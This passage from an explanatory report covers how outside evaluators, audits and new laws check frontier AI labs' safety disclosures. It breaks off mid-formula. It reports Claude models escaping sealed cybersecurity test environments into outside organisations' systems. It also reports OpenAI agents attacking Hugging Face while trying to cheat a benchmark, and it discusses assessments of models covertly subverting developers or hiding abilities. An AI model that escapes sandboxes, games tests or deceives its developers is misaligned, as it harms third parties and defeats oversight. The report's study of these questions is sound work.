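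The proposal is much looser than STREAM. It gives example questions but doesn't set a minimum answer or award points, so a lab could answer "How autonomous are IDMs?" (internally deployed models) with the single word "hours". Companies answered many of the OECD's open questions in much the same way. The strongest models may also be close to the maximum score on the suggested benchmarks. If so, the scores would stop reflecting progress just as labs come to rely on these models most.

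## Reviews by outsiders with access, and what tests and incidents reveal

The records needed to check a lab's public statements usually stay inside the company, so only an outsider with access can compare the two. In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic wrote that none of the employees it had surveyed believed Claude Opus 4.6 met a threshold for automating research. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) corrects this, because METR learned from Anthropic that one of the 16 employees had never directly answered the question. Readers could not have discovered this by checking the public report against a list such as STREAM, because the sentence looked complete.

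### From a mention in a report to an audit

Outsiders work with labs under several arrangements, which differ in what the outsider sees and who controls publication.

| Arrangement | What the outsider sees | Who decides what the public learns | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester summarised in the lab's own report | Usually the model, for a limited time | The lab | The unnamed testers in Google's April 2025 document on Gemini 2.5 Pro |
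| Tester who publishes separately | The model, sometimes with safeguards switched off | The tester, unless the contract gives the lab a say | SecureBio on GPT-5.5 |
| Reviewer of a lab's risk report | The lab's argument and some of the evidence behind it | The reviewer, though the lab may keep a veto | METR on Anthropic's February 2026 report |
| Evaluator placed inside the company | Internal systems, records and staff, within agreed limits | The evaluator, subject to agreed redactions | METR at Anthropic |
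| Auditor | Enough internal evidence to judge the company against stated criteria | Often only the verdict and its scope become public | Certifiers for ISO/IEC 42001 |

Reviewers further down the table generally have more access, but they may not be more independent. For example, a consultancy working inside a lab may see far more than a university group with an ordinary account, but also have much more to lose by criticising the lab.

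Labs also influence the result of a review before it begins. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) notes in a survey of earlier research that developers decide who gets access to their models and in what form. Many rigorous audits need more than the ability to query a model, and researchers who probe one without permission risk losing their accounts or facing legal threats.

### The AEF-1 standard

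The AI Evaluator Forum is a network of independent testing organisations, and its launch programme listed speakers from METR, RAND, SecureBio and Transluce, according to Transluce's *AI Evaluator Forum*. Its members wrote a standard called AEF-1 for how they should conduct assessments. SecureBio helped write the standard and explains how it applies the main requirements.

SecureBio tests a version of the model as close as possible to the one the lab will release. It also asks for versions without safety filters or safety training, to see what the model could do if someone got around its safeguards. If SecureBio considers its access too limited to judge something important, it says so in its public report.

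SecureBio sometimes asks companies to cover the cost of an assessment and sometimes takes no money, and it discloses which. It never accepts funding that depends on the results. This removes the most direct incentive to please a client, though an evaluator that hopes for more work still has a reason to be lenient.

SecureBio chooses its own methods and controls the analysis and writing of its public reports. The developer sees a report before publication and can point out confidential business information, but it cannot remove a result because it is unfavourable. If SecureBio withholds anything, it says whether the omission materially affects its conclusions. It also goes beyond AEF-1 by publishing its own report or statement alongside the developer's where disclosure is appropriate, so that the developer can't quote its findings out of context.

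An outside evaluator's right to publish still depends on its contract with the developer. Anthropic now sorts outside evaluators into three tiers, and those in the lowest, including SecureBio, need the company's permission to publish their results, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants METR employee-level access*, which relays a TechCrunch report. A rule against redacting bad results offers little protection if the developer can block the whole report.

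### METR's review of a risk report

METR was already reviewing Anthropic's risk reports before version 3.0 of the Responsible Scaling Policy provided for outside review. Anthropic gave METR both redacted and unredacted drafts for its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025). The pilot report covered the risk that a model would act on its own in ways that contributed to a later catastrophe. In March 2026, METR (2026) published a similar review for Claude Opus 4.6, again after seeing an unredacted report.

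The review that followed in May covered a different danger, that AI might automate scientific research and speed up the development of dangerous technology. Anthropic argued that there was a very low risk of catastrophe from Opus 4.6, or any less capable Anthropic model, automating research in any field. It used AI research as an early warning for other fields. Most of its autonomy tests had become too easy for its models, so it relied mainly on the survey of 16 employees. The key question was whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the software and tools around it.

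Anthropic gave METR the survey questions, details of how it followed up with participants, an internal review of the report, and some results from its monitoring for signs that AI was accelerating its research. METR also drew on material from its March review, including five passages missing from the public version of that report and answers to more than two dozen questions.

For each of the main claims, METR judged whether Anthropic had presented the evidence clearly, whether the reasoning supported the claim, and whether METR agreed with it. METR agreed that the risk was very low but thought the report's evidence was inadequate to establish this.

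METR's most damaging criticism was that the lowest probability employees could choose was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)". Someone who put the chance at 40% would have chosen the same answer as someone who put it at 1%, so even a unanimous result could not show that the risk was very low. METR recommended adding an option below 1% or letting people enter any percentage.

METR also questioned how Anthropic had collected the answers. Five employees had initially chosen something other than the lowest option. Anthropic messaged them and concluded that they had either been considering a different threshold or become more sceptical of the model on reflection. It did not follow up in the same way with employees whose answers implied less risk. METR had no reason to think that Anthropic had pressed anyone strongly, but it had seen only summaries of the exchanges. One of the five did not directly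 answer the question even after the follow-up.

METR also found gaps in the broader argument. AI could greatly accelerate research without automating all of it, for instance by running every experiment while people chose the overall direction. METR thought AI research would probably give early warning of automation in other fields, but noted that Anthropic had assumed this without arguing for it. METR's own trials with software developers had made it doubt that people can accurately judge how AI affects their work.

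METR agreed with the conclusion largely because of evidence from outside the report. METR had run its own tests on Opus 4.6, and the model had been in public use for months without credible reports that it had automated any dangerous field of research. Based on the report alone, METR would probably have disagreed. A lab deciding whether to release its next model won't have months of public use as evidence, so the weaknesses METR found would matter more then.

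The review led to corrections. METR published an original version of its review and an updated one, which assumed that Anthropic would correct the survey result and add the word "modest" where the report had left it out. METR (2026) recommends reading the original. In the summary of the updated version, METR reports no problem with how Anthropic presented its evidence, and it mentions the problem it had found only in an appendix.

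METR began the review on 6 March and published it on 8 May. Under a non-disclosure agreement, Anthropic checked the text for sensitive information and could have vetoed publication, but it redacted nothing. METR wants to limit future checks to redactions. Anthropic let an unfavourable review appear, and it allowed METR to say publicly throughout that a review was under way, so outsiders might have noticed a veto. METR did not assess whether Anthropic was right to keep the supporting evidence out of the public report. Readers know that some of this evidence exists and broadly what METR made of it, but they can't examine it.

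### One evaluator at four companies

A reviewer of a risk report starts from the lab's own argument, but for its first Frontier Risk Report, METR chose the questions and put them to several companies. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models and to non-public information, such as how they used those models, according to METR's *Progress Report* (2026). Companies also told METR privately about incidents and described how they monitored their AI agents. One METR researcher spent several weeks inside Anthropic with access to internal systems, testing the software that watches for severe misbehaviour.

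The report covered a period, February and March 2026, rather than the release of a particular model. METR considers this approach more promising than assessments at a model's release for judging the risk that models act against their developers' wishes. Meta took part, though it had never filed a Hiroshima report.

Some of the evidence still came only from the companies' own statements. For example, they told METR that they had not deliberately trained their models' written reasoning to look legible. This matters because developers read that reasoning to find out what a model is planning, and such training could make it a less accurate guide. An outsider would need access to the training records to verify the companies' claim.

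### The promises of September 2026

After the attack on Hugging Face, two labs promised independent evaluators much deeper access. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pledged to place evaluators inside his company, and OpenAI's Sam Altman quickly endorsed the idea, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). Altman promised evaluators "employee-like access" to internal systems, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026).

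On 29 September, executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) and Nvidia signed a voluntary accord at the White House. They promised to monitor what their systems can do and whether the systems follow human intentions. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) reports that they also promised to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator" on assessing their safety practices. The word "or" weakens the promise, because an evaluator might study only one model or one safeguard. Signatories can therefore keep the promise without an audit, whatever state law requires of them.

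### What Anthropic had done by December

Anthropic first named Accenture, a consultancy, as its embedded evaluator, with Accenture's AI business Faculty leading the work. Anthropic pays for the work directly, and the two companies have run a joint business group since announcing a partnership in December 2025, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the labs they assess. The joint business group makes Accenture a poor choice by that standard, however capable its staff.

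The later agreement with METR is much stronger. Six METR researchers received company laptops, office space and internal tools roughly comparable to those of Anthropic's own risk assessors. Anthropic also encourages its staff to share information with them as they would with colleagues. METR will publish its own assessments of the company's risks, incidents and practices, and Anthropic has given up the right to block them. Anthropic can still ask METR to remove information in narrow categories, such as customer data, legally privileged material and details of how its models are built. METR may then describe the kind of information it removed and say whether it thinks the removal was justified.

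These terms fix the main weakness of the spring review, in which Anthropic held a veto. METR is so far the only evaluator in the highest of the three tiers, so Accenture apparently isn't in it, despite the earlier announcement. Punto Informatico's *Anthropic sceglie METR per la valutazione dei modelli Claude* explains that Anthropic's conditions for evaluators include independence from the developer, for example owning no shares in it and receiving no funding from it. Accenture would not meet the funding condition.

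### What OpenAI had done by December

On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations for a first phase of assessments. Zvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* sets out the terms.

| Assessor | What it examines | Main restriction |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could covertly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would detect it | It can't publish what staff tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently |
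| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards | The scope is narrower than METR had proposed |
| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's own alignment tests | It has six weeks and can't publish results on models used only inside OpenAI |
| Goodfire | What happens inside models as OpenAI trains them | Its findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers, though it will also publish some |

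Apollo's work comes closest to an audit, because it will assess four stated claims: that training did not reward subversion, that strong testing does not provoke it, that models have not attempted it during internal use, and that the reasoning behind it would be detectable. Six people will work on this for four months and publish two reports. OpenAI may ask the team to remove confidential information, including evidence behind its conclusions, but may not ask for removals just because a finding is unfavourable. If OpenAI declines to confirm something its staff told Apollo, Apollo can report the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions.

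Critics objected that these terms give assessors far less access than an employee has. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, pointed out that none of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages and that only two seem free to talk to employees. If an employee who is not on an approved list contacts Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, that no standards for embedded assessments exist yet, and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time.

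The choice of subjects matters at least as much as the restrictions. Zvi observes that none of the four assessments checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments. OpenAI could therefore give all four organisations access and cooperate fully, and outsiders still could not tell whether it had kept the promises in its safety framework. METR had also proposed a much broader survey of misbehaviour and asked to analyse internal incidents. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that METR argued in October that evaluators of unreleased models should ideally have the same access to code and infrastructure as an employee studying similar questions.

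ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that OpenAI presents the agreements as part of its commitments under the White House accord. That is fair, since the accord commits it to so little. Altman's promise of employee-like access went further, and OpenAI had not kept it by December.

A dispute over dismissals at OpenAI may make the limits on conversation more serious. In October the company fired three safety researchers, saying they had violated its policies on sensitive company information. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believe they were fired for how they had communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputes this. Outsiders can't tell who is right, but employees who believe Balesni and Korbak have a reason to tell assessors less, even in approved conversations.

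Neither lab's new arrangement had yet produced much public information. According to The Geek's *OpenAI допустит независимых аудиторов к своим ИИ-моделям для проверки на саботаж*, no start date for Apollo's four-month project was known in mid-November, so the project could not end before mid-March 2027. METR was investigating incidents at Anthropic. Coverage of these first agreements names no evaluator for Google, Meta, SpaceXAI or Nvidia, although all four signed the accord.

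### What incidents reveal

An incident can contradict a claim that no reviewer had thought to check. In 2026, Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had reached the open internet from cybersecurity test environments that were supposed to be sealed, and had then entered outside organisations' real systems. Someone who had read only that the company tested its models in isolation would have thought the testing was safer than it was.

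OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July while trying to cheat on a cybersecurity benchmark, according to Tom's Guide. The two main public accounts come from OpenAI and from METR, which published its account on 26 August with Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies the risk of people losing control of AI. OpenAI could search its records and question its staff for as long as it liked. The outside team consisted of two people from METR and one from another nonprofit. It initially had two days at OpenAI's offices, and two further invitations brought the total to six days.

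The team had far more material than three people could read, so it delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, which it acknowledged had "significantly worse judgment and reliability than human researchers". Ryan Greenblatt, one of the three, wrote that the agents' output was often wrong, overconfident or missing key details. The outside account is more independent than OpenAI's but less thorough. Where the two accounts agree, both rely on OpenAI's records, which the outside team read in a hurry.

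The outside team's report also covers less than a reader looking for a verdict on the company might expect. METR's *Featured Research* lists it as an investigation of the "agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration". California's lawsuit is about whether OpenAI misled the public about its controls and oversight. Explaining well why the agents acted as they did would not settle that question, though it might help a court understand what the controls had failed to stop.

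Bonta described the attack as one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control" at OpenAI. If the alleged number is roughly right, the public has detailed accounts of only a small part of what went wrong. ITPro reports that the Hugging Face revelations prompted a wave of similar admissions, including one about the hacking of an Australian government website. The order of events suggests some of these might have stayed private if the first case had attracted less attention. Incidents are therefore a poor basis for comparing labs, because the company that reports the most may be the most candid or have the best monitoring.

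Tests of released products don't depend on a lab's candour. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (December 2026) introduced independent scores for how reliably models refuse harmful requests while still answering harmless ones.

### Who pays, and who is qualified

Outside evaluators are mostly small nonprofits reviewing some of the richest companies in the world. METR accepts no payment for its evaluations, but Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI have given it access and free use of their models. It could not do the same work without that access, so the labs have some influence over it. Commercial ties can be much larger. OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion, according to a report in The Information that Zvi cites. Goodfire turned the offer down, which is evidence of its independence, but a company that has recently discussed a sale with a lab is still an awkward choice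 to assess it. ISED advises evaluators to disclose their relationships with developers so that readers can allow for possible bias.

Paying reviewers from a common fund would make them less dependent on the labs they review. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* proposes that frontier companies pool their money, with the Frontier Model Forum providing the first contributions. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) also treats separating payer from evaluator as a central concern, and considers how to collect and distribute such a fund. If the Forum ran the fund, the labs would still be paying collectively and might still favour lenient evaluators, which is a strong argument for an administrator outside the industry.

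*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) recommends rotating evaluators, since people who return to the same company can grow too familiar with it. It also warns that evaluators could lose independence if the developer has too much control over their notes and records. Rotation is sensible but requires several capable organisations. METR currently reviews Anthropic's risk reports, works inside Anthropic, investigates its incidents, and assesses OpenAI's largest training run. The same few organisations also help write the standards for their own work. According to *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, evaluation is concentrated in well-resourced places, and groups from the Global South are consistently underrepresented.

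Evaluators also face a scientific problem that more money and better contracts would not solve. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research told NPR that it is very hard to ensure that test results reveal much beyond the specific settings in which evaluators tested the model. Anka Reuel, who studies AI evaluation at Stanford, said evaluations are becoming less accurate as systems grow more complex, and that the difficulty increases when several agents work together. After the Hugging Face investigation, Greenblatt also lacked good methods for understanding what groups of agents are doing and why.

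## What changes when reporting becomes a legal duty

METR and Apollo Research can read a lab's internal records only because the lab agreed. Until recently, labs were nearly as free to decide what to include in a model report, and a lab that published nothing was at most breaking a promise. The European Union, California, New York and Illinois have now passed laws requiring some of this reporting. The EU and California laws already apply, and the New York and Illinois laws will apply from January 2027.

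| Law | Who must comply | When duties begin | Maximum penalty | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Providers of general-purpose models, with extra duties where a model poses systemic risk (presumed if training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations) | 2 August 2025, with more time for models already on the market | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Enforceable since 2 August 2026; the Commission has sent its first information requests |
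| California SB 53 | Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations; most duties apply only above $500 million in annual revenue | January 2026 | $1 million per violation | In force; critics allege breaches, but no court has found one |
| New York RAISE Act | Same as California | 1 January 2027 | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for each later one | Signed, not yet in force |
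| Illinois SB 315 | Same as California | 1 January 2027 for registration, 1 January 2028 for frameworks and audits | Same as New York | Signed in July 2026, not yet in force |

A developer just above the $500 million revenue threshold would risk a fine of at most 0.2% of its annual revenue for one violation in California, but 3% or more in the EU.

The laws also differ in how they divide information between regulators and the public.

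| Law | What the lab publishes | What it gives only to regulators | What an auditor checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | A summary of training content; in some cases, summaries of its safety framework and model reports | Technical documentation, full frameworks and model reports, serious incidents | No regular audit, but the Commission can test a model itself |
| SB 53 | Its safety framework; a report on each new model, with summaries of risk assessments | Summaries of risks from internal use, normally every three months; critical safety incidents | Nothing |
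| RAISE Act | As in California | As in California, plus a statement of ownership and contacts | Nothing |
| SB 315 | As in California, plus a summary and redacted copy of the audit report | As in New York | Compliance with the law, every year |

### How voluntary practice became law

In the law's opening findings, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), California's legislators acknowledge that the major developers had voluntarily made safety frameworks an industry best practice. But they conclude that some companies' reporting was still too inconsistent or incomplete to protect the public. A large developer must now publish a framework, follow it, and describe its approach to ten subjects. Several of these also appear in the Seoul commitments, such as thresholds, safeguards and the use of outside assessors. Others go beyond those commitments, including the risks from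 models used only inside the company.

SB 53 became milder as it moved through the legislature. Governor Gavin Newsom had vetoed a stricter bill, SB 1047, in 2024. According to the California Legislature's analysis of SB 53, amendments cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million and moved assessments of internal use from public documents to confidential filings. An earlier version would also have required annual outside audits from 2030, according to a California State Assembly analysis, but the enacted law does not require them.

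Newsom presented the law as a blueprint for other states, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. New York and Illinois copied much of it almost word for word. Lawmakers estimate that the three states account for roughly 40% of the American AI market (Dougherty, 2026, Capitol News Illinois). A lab is unlikely to write a separate framework for each state, so the strictest of the three laws may in practice set the standard for the whole country.

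The clearest change from voluntary reporting is the penalty for deception. A company that gave the OECD a false answer risked removal from a list of participants. Under SB 53, a large developer can be fined for a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk from its models, how it manages that risk, or whether it follows its framework. Catastrophic risk means the risk of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes over $1 billion in damage. The ban extends beyond the documents the law requires, so it could cover a blog post or a Hiroshima filing on the same subjects. It would not normally cover a false figure for training data, although the Federal Trade Commission might act on one.

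The ban does not apply to a statement that the company made in good faith and that was reasonable in the circumstances, so an honest but careless mistake may still violate it. Companies may redact trade secrets and security details, but they must generally describe what kind of information they removed and why, and keep the original for five years.

California's duty to report incidents is narrow. Most of the events that count as "critical safety incidents" involve death, injury or damage on a catastrophic scale. The exception is when a model deceives its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. A company would probably have to report an attack like the one on Hugging Face there only if it fit that last description. In Europe, OpenAI notified the authorities of the attack under the AI Act, according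 to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*.

### The EU Code of Practice

Every provider of a general-purpose model must prepare technical documentation, give information about the model to companies that build on it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training content. Providers of models with systemic risk must also test them, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from attack. Providers can show that they comply with these duties by following the voluntary Code of Practice, which independent experts wrote and the EU published in July 2025. It has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security.

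The European Commission lists 21 full signatories to the EU's General Purpose AI Code of Practice, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. xAI signed only the safety chapter. It called other parts of the EU's requirements "profoundly detrimental to innovation" and the copyright rules "clearly over-reach", according to The Decoder's *Google agrees to sign the EU's General Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025). Google signed the full code but warned that parts of the AI Act could have unintended consequences.

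Meta refused to sign the EU code of practice. Its head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, said in July 2025 that the code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the AI Act. Meta still has to comply with the act, but it must prove its compliance another way. Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released* that the companies that signed expected lighter scrutiny and smaller fines. That gives them a reason to sign whether or not they agree with the text.

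A company that accepts the safety chapter must write a framework for managing systemic risk and a report on each model it covers. It has to consider at least four dangers: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyber offence; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. It must analyse each one and decide before release whether the risk is acceptable. It must normally bring in independent evaluators, unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or no qualified evaluator is available. The report must also cover the company's own use of the model, including to develop or evaluate other models. Charnock and colleagues point out that neither the code nor SB 53 specifies which details of internal use a company should disclose.

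Most of this goes to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models. A signatory has to publish summaries of its framework and model reports only where that is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk, and it can remove sensitive material. Signing may therefore do little for outside readers. Mistral has signed the whole code, yet the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) gave it an F for safety frameworks and urged it to publish a full one. Mistral may have sent the AI Office a complete framework, but the public can't tell. Code signatories do have higher transparency scores, but much of that is due to IBM, so the scores don't settle whether signing helps outside readers.

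### The Commission's first requests

For the first year, the AI Office could do little more than talk to companies. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission can test models, restrict their access to the European market and impose fines (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). It can also interview a company's staff and has opened a channel for whistleblowers (Fortune, 2026).

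The AI Office has a small staff for the job. Earlier in the year, 40 of its 140 staff worked on AI safety, according to Agence Europe, and Fortune reported that the office was adding 38 people. The law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026) notes that the office still prefers to begin with informal "technical compliance dialogues" and to use its formal powers if these fail.

The Commission nevertheless sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, three weeks after gaining the power, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* describes two sets of requests. In one, the Commission asked developers of some of the most advanced models, which it did not name, about security, independent evaluations and monitoring after release. The other went to more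 than 30 companies that had neither published a summary of their training content nor joined the informal discussions. Borak's (2026) *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* gives "more than 30" as the total for both sets, so the number in each is uncertain.

Mondaq describes the requests to model providers as legally binding, and the Commission can fine a company for an incorrect or misleading reply. The title on the letters, "Simple request for information", is a little misleading because the act's rules for some AI systems allow companies to decline to answer a simple request.

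If Mondaq's account is right, dozens of companies had not published a training summary a year after the duty began. Some may have had only older models, which get more time to comply. Still, the missing summaries suggest that a legal duty changes little for many companies until somebody enforces it. Arab 48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026) reports that the Commission was still reviewing the replies on 11 October, and stresses that a request does not mean a company has broken the law.

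### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

In California, outsiders began alleging violations almost at once. In February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, and said it was the first to reach "High" for cybersecurity under its Preparedness Framework. The Midas Project argued that this level required special safeguards against a model that deceives its developers, sabotages safety research or hides its abilities, and that OpenAI appeared to have released the model without them. *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) sets out both sides.

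OpenAI replied that it was "confident in our compliance with frontier safety laws, including SB 53". It reads the framework as requiring the extra safeguards only when high cyber risk coincides with long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. Its tests and its internal safety advisers had found no such autonomy in the model. OpenAI conceded that the framework's wording was "ambiguous", and said it had clarified its intent in the safety report published with the model. It acknowledged that it has no definitive test for long-range autonomy and relies on substitutes.

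The critics rejected both parts of this defence. Nathan Calvin of Encode, a group that campaigns for AI regulation, did not find the wording ambiguous. The Midas Project noted that an earlier, less advanced OpenAI model had already topped benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously, and argued that OpenAI should have clarified any unclear rule before the release.

The second objection is the stronger one. Under SB 53, a company can change its framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. Explaining in a model's safety report what a rule was meant to say is a much less clear way to change policy, and it lets the company interpret its promise just when the promise becomes inconvenient. The good-faith exception also covers only statements, so it might not protect OpenAI if the company had failed to follow its framework because it honestly misread it. But outsiders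 cannot establish that OpenAI failed to follow it, because that depends partly on autonomy tests that OpenAI calls provisional.

The attorney general's office would not say whether it was investigating. The Midas Project's later complaint about missing risk tiers also remains an allegation, and the state's lawsuit over the Hugging Face attack is still undecided.

### One lab's framework before and after

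OpenAI's Preparedness Framework dates from 2023, well before SB 53. The Frontier Governance Framework that OpenAI issued in May 2026 to comply with the law differs in several ways.

- **Added:** ratings for harmful manipulation and loss of control, a set of three risk tiers for each danger, and chapters that follow the steps of the EU Code.
- **Kept:** cyber offence and biological weapons, which the new document places within the wider category of weapons of mass destruction.
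- **No longer a separate category:** AI self-improvement. OpenAI's *GPT‑5.3‑Codex System Card* (2026) reports a result for it under the older framework, but it isn't one of the four dangers in the new one. It may fall under loss of control.

OpenAI now promises to assess more than before, but according to the Midas Project, it kept reporting under the older framework and left out the new tiers. If so, the law led to a second document but didn't much change what readers learned about each model.

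The Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI published fuller frameworks as American and European deadlines approached. Google DeepMind, for instance, added manipulation, one of the four dangers in the EU Code; internal use, one of California's ten subjects; and misalignment, which means a model pursuing goals its developers did not intend. The institute also found that some frameworks still lacked numerical thresholds, independent audits or a clear statement of who can stop a release.

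The timing alone is poor evidence that the laws caused these changes. Models were becoming much more capable in the same months, and OpenAI would have had reason to revisit its policy after one of its models reached "High" for cybersecurity, whatever California required. Staff changed too, and public pressure grew as labs disclosed incidents. Most of the original Seoul signatories had published a framework before SB 53 took effect, so the law can't explain why those frameworks exist.

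The wording of the documents is better evidence. OpenAI is unlikely to have arrived at the EU Code's phrase "acceptance determination" by itself. According to Hersey, companies also emphasised EU legislation as an influence on how they govern AI in their 2025 Hiroshima filings. This evidence shows that the law shaped what companies wrote, but it shows little about how they tested or released their models.

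### Audits in Illinois

Of the four laws, the one in Illinois comes closest to checking what developers do. From January 2028, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires each large developer to hire an independent auditor every year. The auditor judges whether the developer has substantially complied with the act's requirements, which include following the developer's own safety framework. None of OpenAI's four outside assessments covers whether the company follows its framework, and the White House accord doesn't require an audit.

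The company must give the auditor access to everything reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of published documents. It may forbid the auditor to copy material or take notes, and may require the work to be done on its premises. The auditor's report must describe any material departures from the law and assess the company's internal controls. The company must publish the report, with redactions, within 30 days of receiving it.

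Neither the auditor nor the lab may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's payment can't depend on the result. Accenture's joint business group with Anthropic might disqualify it from auditing Anthropic, depending on how regulators interpret "financial interest". Suitable auditors could be hard to find. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) warns that financial auditors may lack expertise in AI safety, while AI researchers may lack audit experience or sufficient independence.

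California considered rules for outside certifiers and auditors separately from SB 53. As proposed in 2025, SB 813 would have had the state designate private organisations to certify AI models, and AB 1405 would have required AI auditors to enrol with the state and meet standards of conduct.

As with ISO/IEC 42001, the company sets many of the criteria itself, so an auditor in Illinois could truthfully report full compliance with a framework that commits the company to very little. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* may help slightly, because it requires a framework to describe "in detail" how the company handles each subject, which California's law does not. A new state office can also consider further publication requirements. Companies must report incidents to the office within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California.

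### A higher floor or a minimum text

Supporters of these laws can point to disputes that the voluntary pledges left open, such as the one over Google's late report on Gemini 2.5 Pro. Under SB 53, a developer must publish its report by the time it deploys a model, and deployment means making the model available to outsiders for use. The law makes an exception when the main purpose is to develop or evaluate the model, but a company would struggle to apply it to a product offered to all its free users. Releasing a frontier model with no report, as xAI did with Grok 4, would now clearly violate the law.

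The minimum reporting requirement is less firm for variants of a model. In March 2026, with SB 53 in force, OpenAI issued no system card for GPT-5.4 Pro. A company must report on a "substantially modified" version of an existing model, but it describes in its own framework how it decides when a modification is substantial. A lab could use that discretion to avoid reporting on the most capable version of its model.

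Critics of disclosure laws worry that companies will write only what the law requires, and SB 53 makes that easy. Every developer must state basic facts such as a model's release date and languages, and large ones must also summarize their risk assessments, the results, the role of outside evaluators and other steps they took under their frameworks. The law encourages companies to match industry best practice but doesn't require it. A report could probably comply without human scores for comparison, margins of error or any account of how hard the testers tried, all of which STREAM calls for. Tyler Johnston, who founded the Midas Project, summed up the law as requiring companies to adopt a safety plan of their choice and be honest about it.

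A binding promise is also riskier than a voluntary one, so a careful lawyer might advise a lab to promise less. Less than two months after SB 53 took effect, Anthropic removed its commitment to pause, which fits this theory. But Anthropic gave other reasons, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind had loosened their own commitments before the law applied. The decline in some companies' transparency scores in 2025 also came too early to blame on SB 53.

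So far, the evidence that the law has raised minimum standards, at least on whether and when a lab must publish a report, is stronger than the evidence that labs are generally cutting back to what the law requires. Evidence for either effect on the quality of what labs publish is weak. Researchers could test for both by scoring each lab's model reports from before and after January 2026 against the same list, and including companies the law doesn't cover for comparison. Reed and colleagues' scores for three reports from 2025 would be a useful starting point.

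The confidential filings are harder to judge because California exempts them from its public records law. From January 2027, the state must publish yearly reports on critical safety incidents and whistleblower disclosures, but these will give only anonymous totals. The totals may show how often labs report problems to the state, but they won't identify the labs.

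## Whether the measures agree

Any single measure of a lab's disclosures could mislead, but similar rankings from several measures, built by different people in different ways, would be reassuring. The easiest two to compare are the transparency index of December 2025 and the AI Safety Index that the Future of Life Institute published in July 2026. For the AI Safety Index, the institute compiles evidence on each company under 37 indicators in six domains, such as risk assessment and governance. Seven outside experts give letter grades in the domains they know best. The institute converts the grades to numbers, from 0 for an F to 4.3 for an A+, and averages them.

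### Eight companies, two rankings

Eight companies appear in both indices.

| Company | Transparency score (rank) | Safety score (rank) | Difference in rank, squared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 46 (1) | 2.66 (1) | 0 |
| Google | 41 (2) | 2.01 (3) | 1 |
| OpenAI | 35 (3) | 2.28 (2) | 1 |
| DeepSeek | 32 (4) | 0.47 (7) | 9 |
| Meta | 31 (5) | 1.32 (4) | 1 |
| Alibaba | 26 (6) | 0.87 (5) | 1 |
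| Mistral | 18 (7) | 0.33 (8) | 1 |
| xAI | 14 (8) | 0.65 (6) | 4 |
| **Total** | | | **18** |

Spearman's rank correlation measures how similarly two lists order the same items. It is 1 when the orders are identical, around 0 when they are unrelated, and −1 when one is the reverse of the other. With n companies, and d standing for each company's difference in rank, the calculation is:

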